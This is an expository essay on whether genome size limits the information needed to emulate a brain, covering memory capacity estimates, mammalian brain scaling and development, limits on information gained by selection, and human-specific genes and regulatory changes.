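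Memory tests give a low estimate of how much people retain. In 1986, the psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated from experiments with pictures, words and other material that people store about two bits per second in long-term memory. If the optic nerves deliver 200 million bits per second, that is about one bit in every hundred million. Allowing for forgetting, Landauer put the total for a lifetime at around a billion bits, or 125 megabytes. That would fit in a sixth of the space that the genome takes up.

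Landauer's figure covers what people can show in a memory test. It leaves out most of what it takes to ride a bicycle or recognise a friend's walk, and the brain may use far more synapses to store a fact than the fact needs. Sandberg and Bostrom allow four bytes for the state of each connection, which gives a high estimate of 4,000 terabytes, about 30 million times Landauer's. Their estimate is of storage capacity, and nobody knows how much of that capacity holds what a person has learned.

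Chance could also add a great deal. If it settled one yes-or-no question about the wiring for every ten of a human brain's 10¹⁴ synapses, recording the answers would take 1.25 terabytes, about 1,600 times the size of the genome. Much of this detail, such as the exact shape of a neuron's branches, might not affect how the person thinks or behaves. But someone copying a particular brain wouldn't know in advance which chance details to leave out.

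### Which emulation the objection affects

The genome sets no useful limit on what it takes to emulate a particular individual's brain. Even Landauer's 125 megabytes are not in the DNA, so the emulation requires a scan or some other record of that brain, and we can't infer from the genome's size how detailed the record must be.

Kurzweil could accept this, since his limit covers only innate design. The limit holds up much better for an emulation of a generic member of the species, which can use a random number generator to supply the chance differences in wiring. The worms differed in nearly half their connections, yet all of them functioned. How much the wiring varies, and where, depends on the genome and the cell, so the limit already includes that information.

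Some random outcomes will fail. Hiesinger points out that we see only the winners, the animals whose development went well enough for them to survive. But picking out a success takes very little information. If a fraction p of attempts produce a working brain, a builder can try numbered random seeds until one works, and writing down the number of that seed takes about

log₂(1/p) bits.

If only one attempt in a thousand succeeds, specifying a successful one takes about ten bits. The failed attempts would use computing time but add almost nothing to the instructions.

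Experience is harder to replace than chance. Bostrom thought that cameras, microphones, touch sensors and robot limbs could easily provide the necessary input, and almost any ordinary surroundings would do. A recording would probably not be enough, because a growing brain needs input that changes when it acts. In 1963, Richard Held and Alan Hein put pairs of kittens in a carousel where one walked and the other rode in a basket. Both saw much the same things, but only the kitten that walked learned to guide its paws by sight.

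A builder who wants to do everything in software therefore also has to write code for a body and a world, with objects to handle and, for a human brain, people who respond. The genome places no limit on the length of that code. A modern video game already takes up many times more storage than the human genome, and its characters are poor substitutes for the people a child grows up with. The builder could avoid writing the world by using a robot body in a real home, but then the brain would have to develop at the speed of a child's.

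## Whether mammalian brains are one design at different sizes

If all mammalian brains share one design, emulating a mouse brain would solve most of the problem of emulating a human one. A mouse brain has about 70 million neurons, less than a thousandth of the number in a human brain, so a working mouse emulation should come much sooner.

Bostrom argued along these lines in 1998, though he was thinking of machines that work on the brain's principles, not of emulations. He cited the rewired ferrets and other signs of the cortex's flexibility, and pointed out that the cortex looks much alike from region to region and even from species to species, with the same layers, similar neurons and similar connections. He added that humans pulled ahead of other apes too quickly for evolution to have built much specific content into the extra cortex. He concluded that the human advantage may come from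 "relatively simple changes in just a few basic parameters".

Our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees about seven million years ago, or some 300,000 generations. At one bit per generation, the rate Yudkowsky assumed for mammals, selection could have added roughly 300,000 bits, or 38 kilobytes. That is tiny next to the genome but enough for 30,000 settings of ten bits each, and the true rate may be higher. So the short time is a good reason to think that humans and chimpanzees share nearly all of their design, but it doesn't show that they differ in only a few parameters.

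Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and the brain, goes further than Bostrom. He thinks that all mammal brains share one core architecture, that a mouse brain has every important component of a human brain, and that primate brains are special mainly because their settings work better at large sizes. He credits human intelligence to culture, which lets each person learn from many earlier lifetimes, and thinks a human who grew up among animals would be only a clever animal.

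### Late equals large

The best-known evidence for a shared design is *Linked regularities in the development and evolution of mammalian brains* (1995), in which the psychologists Barbara Finlay and Richard Darlington analysed the brains of 131 species of primates, bats and insectivores (small insect-eaters such as shrews). The size of the whole brain predicted the size of nearly every major part, from the medulla at the top of the spinal cord to the cortex. One factor, roughly overall size, accounted for about 96 per cent of the variation between species. Most of the rest had to do with smell, because the olfactory bulb and the regions that work with it vary more freely.

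The parts of the brain don't all scale at the same rate. *Testing hypotheses of developmental constraints on mammalian brain partition evolution, using marsupials* (Carlisle, Selwood and colleagues, 2017) gives figures for adult marsupials, the group that includes kangaroos and opossums. When the rest of the brain is ten times larger, the cerebrum (the cortex and some structures beneath it) is about 16 times larger and the medulla is only about seven times larger.

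Finlay and Darlington noticed that the parts of the brain that grow most are the ones that produce their neurons latest, a rule biologists shorten to "late equals large". The order of neurogenesis is much the same in all the mammals they looked at. Charvet (2017) notes that the cortex and cerebellum produce neurons for longer than the thalamus and medulla, and that the difference is clearest in animals that develop slowly, such as primates.

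An invented example shows how the rule could work. Suppose progenitors double once a day, and that they stop after 10 days in the medulla and after 20 days in the cortex. Now let evolution stretch the whole schedule by a fifth, so that they stop after 12 and 24 days. The medulla gets two more doublings and ends up four times larger, while the cortex gets four more and ends up sixteen times larger. If T is the number of days for the medulla:

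medulla ∝ 2ᵀ, cortex ∝ 2²ᵀ = (2ᵀ)²

The cortex therefore grows as the square of the medulla, however far the schedule stretches, and a single number determines the size of both. Real progenitors don't all stop dividing at once, and the real exponents are much closer to 1, but the same principle applies.

The brain development schedules of different species look like stretched versions of each other. *Modeling Transformations of Neurodevelopmental Sequences across Mammalian Species* (Workman, Charvet and colleagues, 2013) fits one timetable of 271 events to 18 mammals, including humans, macaque monkeys, rodents and marsupials. The predicted and observed dates have a correlation of 0.99, but a correlation that high is easier to get when some species take weeks to reach stages that others take months to reach. The timetable also needs exceptions, because in most of the species, though not in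 rodents or the rabbit, the cortex produces its neurons later than the general pattern predicts.

If one schedule governs the whole brain, selection for any particular ability would tend to enlarge every part of the brain except those for smell. Finlay and Darlington (2001) suggested that the large cortex could be a "spandrel", a by-product of how brains grow that animals later put to use. This helps Bostrom's case, because it means evolution could have produced a much larger cortex without a new plan for it.

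### How a few extra divisions enlarge the cortex

In 1988 the neuroscientist Pasko Rakic proposed a mechanism called the radial unit hypothesis. Before neurogenesis, the founder cells along the inner wall of the neural tube divide symmetrically, each becoming two founders. Later they divide asymmetrically, so that one daughter remains a progenitor and the other becomes a neuron. The new neurons climb outwards along the progenitor's fibre, and each founder ends up with a column of neurons above it. The number of columns determines the cortex's area, and the number of neurons in each determines its thickness.

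Extra time has very different effects in the two phases. If there are F founders, then r more symmetric rounds give

F × 2ʳ columns,

but r more asymmetric rounds add only about r neurons to each column. The human cortex has roughly a thousand times the area of a mouse's and ten times that of a macaque's, yet it is only two or three times as thick as the mouse's. Since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, ten extra symmetric rounds would cover the difference from the mouse, and three or four would cover the difference from the macaque. At 45 hours per round, a figure from macaques, ten rounds take 19 days. The instruction "do ten more rounds" takes up a few bits.

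However, the columns are not identical. Many models of cortical growth assumed that every mammal has about 147,000 neurons under each square millimetre of cortex, a figure from a 1980 study. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues found that the number varies at least threefold among primates alone, as she reports in her chapter in *In the Light of Evolution* (2013). A larger cortex is therefore not just more copies of a standard column, though doubling is still a plausible explanation for its width.

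Lewitus, Kelava and colleagues (2014), in *An Adaptive Threshold in Mammalian Neocortical Evolution*, asked how much of the difference between species comes from time alone. They compared cortical folding in 102 mammals and found two groups, divided at about a billion cortical neurons. The less folded group includes mice and marmosets (small monkeys), and the highly folded group includes macaques, humans and dolphins. The highly folded species build about 14 times as much brain per day of pregnancy as the less folded ones.

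They then modelled how 17 species produce cortical neurons, using the number of founder cells, the length of each division cycle, the length of neurogenesis and the mix of progenitor types. With the mouse's mix, the model came within 2 per cent of the right number of neurons for mice and rats, but fell more than 80 per cent short for the highly folded species. With the human mix, it came within 5 per cent for all six highly folded species, but overshot by more than 150 per cent for the others.

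The two mixes differ in what happens to basal progenitors, cells that have moved away from the inner wall. In mice, a basal progenitor typically divides once, into two neurons. In humans and macaques, it can first divide into two more basal progenitors, which multiplies the number of neurons it eventually produces. To make a billion cortical neurons, a mouse would need 14 times its normal period of neurogenesis with its own mix, but four times with the human mix.

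Lewitus and colleagues conclude that species within each group differ only in how long neurogenesis lasts. On this account, the human cortex is three times the size of a chimpanzee's because human neurogenesis runs modestly longer. The evidence is decent in the highly folded group, where one mix of progenitors had to work for all six species. It is weaker in the less folded group, where larger brains needed a different mix from the mouse's. For some species nobody had measured the progenitors, so the researchers adjusted the mix until the model gave the right answer.

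Their results suggest that changing one number isn't enough to get from a mouse brain to a human one, because mouse progenitors would also have to divide differently. But a second kind of division is a small addition to a programme, and Bostrom allowed for a few parameters.

### Rodent neurons and primate neurons

A brain can also grow because its neurons get bigger. Herculano-Houzel's laboratory found that it could count neurons quickly by turning the brain into a soup of loose cell nuclei and counting a sample. Dividing the mass of the tissue by the number of neurons gives an idea of how large the neurons are, including their branches.

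In rodents, brain mass grows as the number of neurons to the power of about 1.5, so a brain with ten times the neurons is about 35 times heavier. In primates the exponent is about 1, and the same increase makes the brain only 10 or 11 times heavier. Neurons get much larger as their number increases in rodents, but hardly at all in primates. By the rodent rule, a human-sized brain of 1.5 kilograms would have about 12 billion neurons, and a brain with the human number of 86 billion would weigh around 30 kilograms.

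The human brain has about as many neurons as expected for a primate brain of its size, and Herculano-Houzel calls it "a scaled-up primate brain". Her counts therefore support a single design within primates but not across all mammals. An engineer who enlarged a mouse emulation would have to change how neuron size scales with neuron number, and neuron size affects how long signals take to arrive.

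Herculano-Houzel, Manger and Kaas (2014), in *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, extended the comparison to 41 species in six groups. In the cortex, every group except the primates follows the same rule. In the cerebellum, primates and insectivores each depart from the common rule in a different way. In the remaining parts, from the brainstem to the striatum, the exceptions are the artiodactyls, hoofed animals such as pigs and antelopes. The paper concludes that some changes affected the whole brain and others affected single parts.

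Their figures for the smallest and largest brain parts in the sample show how uneven the growth has been:

| | Smoky shrew | Human | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons in the cortex | 9.8 million | 16 billion | 1,633-fold |
| Neurons in the cerebellum | 21 million | 69 billion | 3,285-fold |
| Neurons in the rest of the brain | 6 million | 690 million | 115-fold |

Whether these brains have the same proportions depends on which regions we compare. The ratio of neurons in the cerebellum to neurons in the cortex is fairly similar, at about two in the shrew and about four in humans. But the ratio of neurons in the cortex to neurons outside both regions is less than two in the shrew and 23 in humans. "Late equals large" predicts a shift in that direction, since the cortex and cerebellum finish developing late.

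The wiring also changes with size. In primates, the number of cortical neurons that send a fibre through the white matter, the brain's long-distance cabling, grows as the total number of cortical neurons to the power of 0.841. A cortex with ten times as many neurons therefore has only about seven times as many with long fibres. Duplicating every neuron in an emulation of a small monkey's brain and connecting the copies in the same way would produce the wrong network for a larger monkey. The correction is simple, but it had to be measured in real brains.

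### Parts that change on their own

In 2000, the biologists Robert Barton and Paul Harvey argued that mosaic evolution, in which parts of the brain change separately, had shaped mammalian brains much more than Finlay and Darlington thought. The neocortex, which makes up most of the cortex, is about five times larger in primates than in insectivores after allowing for the size of the rest of the brain. They also found that strongly interconnected parts had changed together, independently of other parts. *Understanding the Evolution of Mammalian Brain Structures* points out that both sides used the same data on mammals.

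A single factor, overall brain size, can explain 96 per cent of the variation even when one region is five times larger than expected, because the percentage refers to logarithms of size across brains whose sizes differ by a factor of thousands. Suppose the base-10 logarithm of a region's size has a standard deviation of 1, which is plausible for a sample like this. If overall brain size explains 96 per cent of the variance, the remaining standard deviation is √0.04 = 0.2, which corresponds to a factor of 10⁰·², or about 1.6. The region would then be at least 1.6 times larger or smaller than predicted in roughly a third of species, and at least 2.5 times larger or smaller in about one in twenty. A neurologist would consider either difference enormous between two people.

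Carlisle and colleagues found the same problem in scans of three marsupial species as they grew. For every part except the olfactory bulb, brain size explained at least 97 per cent of the variation. Yet at a brain volume of about 2.3 millilitres, a young wallaby had half as much cerebellum as a young possum and 40 per cent more hippocampus. They also found no sign that the order of neurogenesis controls how the parts grow. The cerebrum didn't start growing particularly late, and each species had its own pattern.

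This weakens the timing explanation more than the case that adult brains are alike, because most parts of the wallaby's and possum's brains grew differently but reached similar sizes by adulthood. The study also measured volume, which includes branches, fibres and supporting cells, so it could have missed a connection between timing and the number of neurons.

Montgomery, Mundy and Barton (2016), in *Brain evolution and development*, later offered another explanation, arguing that parts change together mainly because they work together. If an animal benefits from sharper vision, a larger visual cortex is little use without a larger relay station to supply it, so selection enlarges both. Stout (2001) had already found some of both patterns in 48 primates. Two factors explained about 93 per cent of the variation, but the visual structures also varied in size as a group.

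Finlay, Darlington and Nicastro replied to their critics that they had never claimed development was the only influence. They had tried to divide the variation among shared development, changes to whole systems and changes to single parts, and shared development accounted for more of it than expected. Finlay later suggested that behaviour differs between species mostly because of changes in sense organs, muscles and motivation, which can evolve without changing the brain's proportions.

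The sizes of brain parts can't settle this disagreement. Avin, Currie and Montgomery (2021), in *An agent-based model clarifies the importance of functional and developmental integration*, simulated evolving populations with very simple brains. Parts evolved together when they shared a developmental process, but also when they only depended on each other to be useful. Likewise, Willemet (2020), in *Mosaic and Concerted Brain Evolution*, separates the observation that parts that develop late tend to be large from the claim that the developmental timetable makes them large.

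More recent comparisons give some support to both sides. In *Diversity and evolution of cerebellar folding in mammals*, a single component captured 96.4 per cent of the variation in measurements of the cerebellum, cerebrum and body, which is close to the 1995 figure and open to the same objection. *Phylogenetic comparative analysis of the cerebello-cerebral system in 34 species* examined crura I and II, two areas of the cerebellum that work with the parts of the cortex involved in abstract thought. These areas are very large in humans, but they grow faster than the rest of the cerebellum throughout the primates, so humans are at the far end of the trend. Most species in that study were represented by a single brain.

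*Morphological and anatomical variations in subcortical anatomy between humans and chimpanzees* (2026) fits the single-design view less neatly. In three structures beneath the cortex, it found that the areas that had expanded most in humans were more heritable, meaning that genetic differences explain more of the variation between people. Earlier work on the cortex found the opposite. Stretching one developmental timetable wouldn't obviously produce both patterns, although measurements of shape can't show which cells changed.

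A reasonable compromise is that each group of mammals has its own brain proportions. In *Evolution of mammalian brains*, a report on work by Damon Clark and colleagues, Lee (2001) says that the parts of a human brain have similar proportions to the parts of a lemur brain, despite the huge difference in size. Proportions vary much less within a group than between groups. A small monkey would then be a better starting point for emulating a human brain than a mouse with the same number of neurons.

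### Large brains that don't talk

Mammal brains range from under 0.1 grams in the Etruscan shrew to over 9 kilograms in the sperm whale, according to *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*. If human abilities came from enlarging a common design, whales and elephants should have them too.

Bostrom raised this objection himself and described an experiment with two dolphins. A net divided their pool, and a mechanism at one end released fish into both halves. Once the first dolphin had learned to work the mechanism, the researchers moved it to the other end and put the second dolphin next to the mechanism. If dolphins had language, the first could have told the second what to do and been fed as a result. But the second took as long to learn as the first had. This is only one experiment, but nobody has found clear evidence of human-like language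 in any other animal either.

Bostrom answered that a very simple difference might explain the gap. Perhaps the human cortex, unlike the whale's, comes with a drive to learn about abstract relationships. He thought it more likely that the human cortex has some structures other animals lack, but he thought small changes in parameters could have produced those too. This is possible, but he gave no direct evidence for it. A defender of the few-parameters view can always suggest another parameter to explain an animal that doesn't fit, so the suggestion is weak support for the view until someone finds the parameter.

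Herculano-Houzel proposed a more testable answer, that whales have fewer neurons than their size suggests. In 2013 she calculated that a 3.65-kilogram whale brain would have 212 billion neurons under the primate rule but only 21 billion under the rodent rule. She thought the rodent rule was more likely to hold, and predicted that humans have more neurons than any other animal.

Later counts went against the prediction. In 2014 her own group counted 257 billion neurons in the brain of an African elephant, three times the human number. About 98 per cent of them were in the cerebellum, and the cortex had only 5.6 billion, about a third of the human figure. Humans could therefore still have the most neurons in the cortex. But in the same year, another group estimated that the long-finned pilot whale has 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, more than twice as many as humans. That group used a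 different method, counting cells in thin slices, so the comparison isn't perfect. If the estimate is even roughly right, humans don't have the most cortical neurons, and something other than the number of these neurons must explain why people talk and pilot whales apparently don't.

The elephant's brain also departs from the usual proportions. It has about 45 neurons in the cerebellum for each one in the cortex, compared with about four in most of the mammals Herculano-Houzel had studied before. The extra neurons may help control the trunk. Nobody would have predicted this ratio by scaling up a smaller mammal's brain.

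Ghazanfar, in *Phylogeny and Ontogeny in Human Neuroscience*, argues against the same idea using small human brains. Some people with microcephaly, a condition in which the brain stays unusually small, have brains about the size of a chimpanzee's and can still use language, within limits. Chimpanzees raised in human homes have learned some signs, but nothing like a child's grammar. This is strong evidence against the view that size and culture explain everything, because both groups have brains of similar size and people to learn from.

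Ghazanfar also describes differences in wiring. The arcuate fasciculus is a bundle of fibres that links regions at the front of the brain with regions further back, including ones people use for language. In humans it spreads widely through the temporal lobe, at the side of the brain. It has far fewer endings there in chimpanzees and none in macaques. Ghazanfar therefore rejects the idea that mammalian brains differ only in size. He does accept that humans have the number of neurons expected of a scaled-up primate and don't seem to have any cortical areas that other Old World primates lack.

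Some of Ghazanfar's examples could even support Bostrom's view. A macaque is born with about 65 per cent of its adult brain size and a human with about 25 per cent, so much more of a human's brain growth happens while the child is watching and listening. Shifting the timing of birth is a simple change that could greatly affect what the brain learns.

Cannell's critics also cite an experiment in which researchers put human progenitors of glial cells, the brain's supporting cells, into young mice. The human cells spread through the mice's brains, and the mice learned several tasks faster. Cannell admitted the result was a surprise. The two species' cells are similar enough to work together, but they evidently differ in some way that affects learning even in a mouse-sized brain.

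### What "the same programme" can mean

The claim that all mammals build their brains by the same programme could mean that their brains develop through the same stages, end up with the same proportions, or contain the same circuits.

There is very good evidence that mammalian brains develop through shared stages. A simulation that grows a human brain could probably reuse most of the sequence of stages from a simulated mouse, with new timings and at least one new kind of cell division.

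Shared proportions are only a rough rule, and the rule holds better within groups of mammals than across them. Mosaic evolution, the long-debated idea that brain regions can change size independently, is still consistent with a compact brain design. Even if evolution could set the sizes of 100 regions independently, with ten bits for each, the settings would take up only 125 bytes. One couldn't work out all the human settings from a single measure of size, but anatomists can measure the regions in human brains.

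An emulation depends most on the circuits, and comparisons of size and neuron number reveal almost nothing about them, because two regions with the same volume and number of cells can do quite different things. Since mammals share cortical layers and cell types, a good model of mouse cortex would probably carry over in large part to humans, including much of how synapses change with learning. The arcuate fasciculus and the mice with human glia show that some differences would remain, and researchers would have to study human tissue to learn each one. The cubic millimetre or so of cortex that researchers have densely mapped in each species is far too little to tell how many differences there are.

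## The genetic changes behind a larger human brain

Geneticists can now list nearly every difference between human and chimpanzee DNA. The list gives us another way to estimate how much the design of a human brain differs from an ape's, if we can tell which differences matter.

### How many changes there are

The claim that humans and chimpanzees share 99 per cent of their DNA applies only to the parts of the two genomes that correspond. About one letter in a hundred differs in those parts, as the geneticist Katie Pollard explains in Live Science's *Do humans and chimps really share nearly 99% of their DNA?* The first draft of the chimpanzee genome, published in 2005, differed from the human one at about 35 million single letters.

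That draft had many gaps. Yoo, Rhie and colleagues (2025), in *Complete sequencing of ape genomes*, filled nearly all of them for six species of ape. When they compared two species, between 12.5 and 27.3 per cent of one genome had no simple one-to-one match in the other, depending on the pair. The older figure left out DNA without a match, so the two results are consistent. A single copying error can duplicate or delete thousands of letters, so the larger figure doesn't imply many more mutations. Much of the unmatched DNA consists of repeats near the middles and ends of chromosomes, although some of it contains genes. Yoo and colleagues searched 19,244 primate genes for ones largely restricted to humans and found six candidates.

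Most of the single-letter differences probably do nothing, because chance alone produces differences in great numbers. At one error per hundred million letters, each new copy of the genome carries about 31 mutations. If a population contains n copies of the genome, 31n mutations arise in each generation. A mutation with no effect has a 1 in n chance of eventually replacing every other version, so the number that spread to the whole population is

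31n × 1/n = 31 per generation,

however large the population is. Yoo and colleagues date the split between humans and chimpanzees to between 5.5 and 6.3 million years ago, a little later than the seven million years assumed earlier. At 25 years per generation, that is about 240,000 generations, enough for 7 million harmless changes on each side. Most of the other differences are probably older. The common ancestors were a large and varied population, and the two species inherited different versions of many letters from them.

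Luo, Mangan and colleagues (2025), in *Intraspecific sequence variation and complete genomes refine the identification of rapidly evolved regions in humans*, also expect only a small fraction of the differences to matter much. They looked for regions with at least 29 changes within 500 letters. An earlier search of one human genome had found 3,268 such regions, but some of the changes in them vary from person to person. Luo and colleagues used eight human genome sequences to exclude that variation and found 1,596 regions, which cover 0.05 per cent of the genome. Some of these regions changed quickly partly because they mutate easily, so the changes in them aren't necessarily improvements.

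### How much selection could have added

Worden tried to limit the useful changes without looking at DNA at all. His speed limit of 1995 concerns the information that a species' traits express. If half of a species has blue eyes and half brown, and selection leaves only blue, the species has gained one bit. It also gains one bit if the typical spread of body weights narrows from 10 kilograms either side of the average to 5. When each pair has N offspring on average, the long-run gain across all traits is at most about

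log₂(N/2) bits per generation.

Selection also has to improve the immune system, the gut and the rest of the body, so Worden allows the brain a tenth of a bit per generation. Animals have had brains for perhaps 100 million generations, which limits the design of any brain to about 10 million bits, or 1.25 megabytes. That is a twentieth of Kurzweil's figure. The human brain grew rapidly over the last two million years, or about 80,000 generations, which add one kilobyte at that rate. (Worden gives 10,000 generations, which would make each one 200 years long.) He concludes that humans have more neural circuits than other primates, but hardly any new kinds of circuit.

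The physicist David MacKay disputed the limit in 1999. In his model, every good letter in the genome adds a little to an animal's fitness, and the less fit half of each generation dies. Sex shuffles good letters into new combinations, so a genome of G bits can gain about √G bits per generation. For 100 million bits, that is 10,000 bits per generation. Worden answers that fitness doesn't add up like this, because if a chain of chemical reactions needs five enzymes and one fails, the other four are useless.

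In *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022) give a more general limit, which depends on how strongly selection acts on each gene. Strong selection is inefficient because many of the deaths make a good variant spread faster but do little to change whether it spreads. When selection is weak and acts on many genes at once, the limit on information per unit of selection is higher by a factor of the population size. They calculate that humans could in theory gain 600 million bits in a million generations, though they think this is unlikely to have happened. *The “New Synthesis”* makes a similar case for weak selection but adds that interactions between genes reduce its efficiency, which partly supports Worden.

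The choice of rate makes an enormous difference to what selection could have added since the split from chimpanzees:

| Assumed rate | Gain over 240,000 generations |
|---|---|
| 0.1 bits per generation (Worden, brain only) | 3 kilobytes |
| 1 bit per generation (whole body) | 30 kilobytes |
| 600 bits per generation (Hledík and colleagues' theoretical case, whole genome) | 18 megabytes |

The true figure is probably much nearer the top of the table than the bottom, because some selection was strong and some of its gains were later lost. But we can't infer this from the time since the split alone.

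A more serious problem with Worden's conclusion about circuits is that a gain of one kilobyte is compatible with a brain that works quite differently. Hledík and colleagues prove that the information selection puts into an animal's traits can't exceed the information it puts into the genome. But if one changed letter of DNA alters a thousand traits together, the total is still at most two bits, because the traits don't vary independently.

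### Extra copies of genes

The human cortex has about twice as many neurons as the cortex of any other great ape, according to *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution* (Lancaster, 2024). The extra eight billion neurons amount to almost three million for every hour of neurogenesis. Lancaster attributes them to a larger stock of progenitor cells and a longer period of production. Several genes that only humans have seem to help enlarge the stock of progenitors.

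The best-tested gene is *ARHGAP11B*. About five million years ago, a copying error duplicated part of an older gene, *ARHGAP11A*. Later, one letter of the copy changed from C to G. Because of that change, cells cut an extra 55 letters out of the gene's RNA, and the protein ends in a new sequence of 47 amino acids. When Wieland Huttner's group in Dresden put the gene into mouse embryos, the embryos produced more basal progenitors. In about half of the cases, the normally smooth mouse cortex began to fold. A version of the gene without the one-letter change did not increase the number of basal progenitors.

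In 2020, Huttner's group and colleagues in Japan tested *ARHGAP11B* in marmosets, whose brains are also nearly smooth. They used the human gene's own control sequence so that the gene would switch on at about the right time and place. The fetuses had more basal progenitors, more neurons in the upper layers and a larger, more folded cortex. The researchers removed the fetuses about 100 days into a pregnancy of about 150, partly for ethical reasons, so nobody knows how such a marmoset would behave. Mice with the gene kept their larger cortex into adulthood, were less anxious and did better on tests of flexible memory.

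In chimpanzee organoids (small balls of brain-like tissue grown from stem cells), *ARHGAP11B* doubled the number of basal progenitors. Blocking it in human organoids reduced their number to the chimpanzee level. This is good evidence that the gene matters early in development, but organoids never become complete brains, and an extra progenitor does not necessarily produce a fixed number of extra neurons. To explain how the gene works, researchers first looked for an effect on the signalling pathway that *ARHGAP11A* controls. They later found the *ARHGAP11B* protein in mitochondria, where it changes how progenitors use the nutrient glutamine.

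The *NOTCH2NL* genes are partial copies of *NOTCH2*, which helps keep progenitors from turning into neurons. Two groups described them in 2018. One removed them from human organoids, and the progenitors matured into neurons too early. The other added one of them to human progenitors, which kept dividing longer and eventually produced more neurons. People who lack a stretch of chromosome 1 that includes some of these genes often have small heads, and people with an extra copy of it often have large ones, but the stretch also contains other genes.

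The 2018 work dated the working copies to three or four million years ago. In 2025, Taylor Real, Evan Eichler and colleagues used complete genomes, 70 from humans and 12 from apes, and estimated about 2.1 million years. They also found that apes had duplicated *NOTCH2* separately, but without producing working copies like the human ones. Of the human copies, only *NOTCH2NLA* was present in every human sequence. The number of other copies varied, so healthy people evidently don't all need the same set.

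*SRGAP2C* affects synapses instead of progenitors. It is an incomplete copy of *SRGAP2* that arose between two and three million years ago. Its protein binds to the original protein and disables it. Mouse neurons with *SRGAP2C* grow more dendritic spines, the small bumps where most excitatory synapses form, and the spines mature more slowly. In a later experiment, mice with the gene had more connections from other cortical neurons to neurons in the upper layers of the cortex, and were better at telling textures apart with their whiskers. When researchers reduced the activity of *SRGAP2C* and a sister copy in human neurons transplanted into mice, the synapses matured much faster than human synapses normally do.

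*SRGAP2C*, a short piece of extra DNA, has changed how many connections a human neuron receives, where they come from and how long they take to mature. Each of these changes would affect what a brain learns even if the number of neurons stayed the same, which is hard to fit with the view that humans simply have a bigger primate brain.

### Changes to the switches

Most of the other candidates are in regulatory DNA. Human accelerated regions are stretches that stayed almost the same throughout mammalian evolution and then changed about ten times faster than expected in humans, according to UCSF's *Human Chromosomes Evolved at Hyperspeed to Give Us Better Brains* (2025). The article reports that, in work led by Yin Shen, human neurons grew several neurites (the thin projections that become axons and dendrites), while chimpanzee neurons grown in the same way tended to have only one.

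UCSF also says that these regions make up much of the 1 per cent difference between the two genomes, which can't be right. Geneticists have catalogued about 3,000 of them, each a couple of hundred letters long. Together they contain well under a million letters, so even if every letter had changed, they would account for less than 3 per cent of the 35 million differences.

The effect on brain size is clearest for a region called HARE5, which controls a nearby gene for a receptor in a growth-signalling pathway. The human and chimpanzee versions differ in only a few places. In 2015, Debra Silver's group at Duke University used each version to switch on extra copies of the receptor gene in mice. The cortex was about 12 per cent larger with the human version than with the chimpanzee one. In a more realistic test ten years later, the group replaced the mouse's own version with the human one, and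 the mice's brains were about 6.5 per cent larger than normal. Further experiments in human and chimpanzee cells traced the increase in progenitors to four DNA letters.

One region therefore falls far short of explaining a threefold difference in size. But if other changes each had an effect of 6.5 per cent and the effects multiplied, 18 such changes would be enough, since 1.065¹⁸ ≈ 3.1. Nobody knows whether the effects multiply, or whether an effect in mice would be the same size in apes.

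Many genetic changes could have contributed to the larger human brain. The Brighter Side of News' *Researchers identify nearly 600 genetic differences in human chimpanzee and gorilla brains* describes organoids in which 599 possible regulatory regions were more accessible in human basal radial glia, one kind of basal progenitor, than in the same cells from apes. The researchers disrupted two of the genes involved. Both disruptions made the progenitors' shape less normal, and one also reduced the number of neurons. Many of the other candidates may have no effect.

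Some of the important changes could have happened in the chimpanzee lineage. A virus that infected the ancestors of chimpanzees left about 7,000 letters of DNA in a gene called *LINC00662*. Cells silence viral DNA with chemical tags, and here the tags spread and silenced the gene as well, while it stayed active in humans. When researchers cut the viral DNA out of chimpanzee cells, the gene turned back on, according to Discover Magazine's *An Ancient Pandemic Left a Gene Silent in Chimpanzees*. Turning the gene off in human organoids weakened the signs that young neurons were growing branches.

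### Evidence that more than size changed

Gene duplication may have accompanied larger brains in other mammals too. In 2014, Atahualpa Castillo-Morales, Araxi Urrutia and colleagues compared the genomes of 39 species and found that more gene families than expected by chance had grown in species with large brains for their body size. Genes for signalling between cells, guiding cell movement and immunity were especially common among them. There would be no obvious reason for these families to grow if a larger brain needed only a longer schedule of cell division. But the finding is a correlation, and the immune genes could have multiplied because large-brained animals tend to live long and meet many diseases. The study checked for lifespan but couldn't rule out every such link.

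Cell types provide better evidence for the "few changes" view. The human cortex has the same layers as the cortex of other great apes, and similar proportions of cell types. Lancaster reports that a comparison of primates found no type of neuron unique to humans. Researchers have often had to withdraw claims that a type of neuron is special to humans. For example, they once thought that only humans and their close relatives had von Economo neurons, but later found them in other mammals.

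Atlases that sort brain cells by the genes they express have led to a similar correction. In 2020, researchers described a type of inhibitory neuron in the striatum, a region deep in the brain, that primates had and mice seemed to lack. A developmental comparison published in 2025 found the same early class of cells in pigs and ferrets, and a rare counterpart in mice. The class is therefore not new to primates, though its cells differ in location and number between species. Another 2025 atlas, which covers human cortex from the first trimester to adolescence, describes a progenitor that can produce inhibitory neurons and two kinds of supporting cell within the cortex. A simulation based on the usual account, in which inhibitory neurons migrate into the cortex from outside, would have to add this progenitor.

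Cells of the same type can still behave differently if they use their genes differently. In 2023, Nikolas Jorstad and colleagues compared one region of the cortex in humans, chimpanzees, gorillas and two species of monkey. Only a few hundred genes had a distinctively human pattern of activity, and many of them affect synapses and signalling. A few hundred is a small share of 20,000 genes, but altering a few proteins can be enough to change a synapse's learning rule.

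The mouse is a much worse guide to the human brain than the chimpanzee is. *FOXP2*, a regulator that matters for speech, is active in layers 3 to 6 of the primate cortex but only in layer 6 in other mammals. Human cortical neurons also branch far more elaborately and have larger spines than rodent neurons. According to Lancaster, human neurons have longer dendrites than even chimpanzee neurons in every cortical area examined.

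Human neurons also have unusual electrical properties. Mark Harnett's group at MIT recorded from large neurons in layer 5 of the cortex in ten mammals, from shrews to humans. In the other nine species, the number of ion channels, the pores that carry current across a neuron's membrane, increased predictably with the size of the neuron. Human neurons had far fewer channels than expected for their size. The sample included two monkeys but no apes, so the difference may have evolved before humans did.

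In 2020, another group found that dendrites in the upper layers of human cortex can produce calcium spikes that are strongest at a certain level of input and weaker above it. In a model, this let one dendrite respond when either of two inputs was active but not when both were, a task that people had thought needed a network of neurons. The tissue in such studies comes from patients having brain surgery, often for epilepsy, so researchers can't rule out every effect of illness or treatment. Even so, a model of human cortex built from mouse neurons could easily get these properties wrong.

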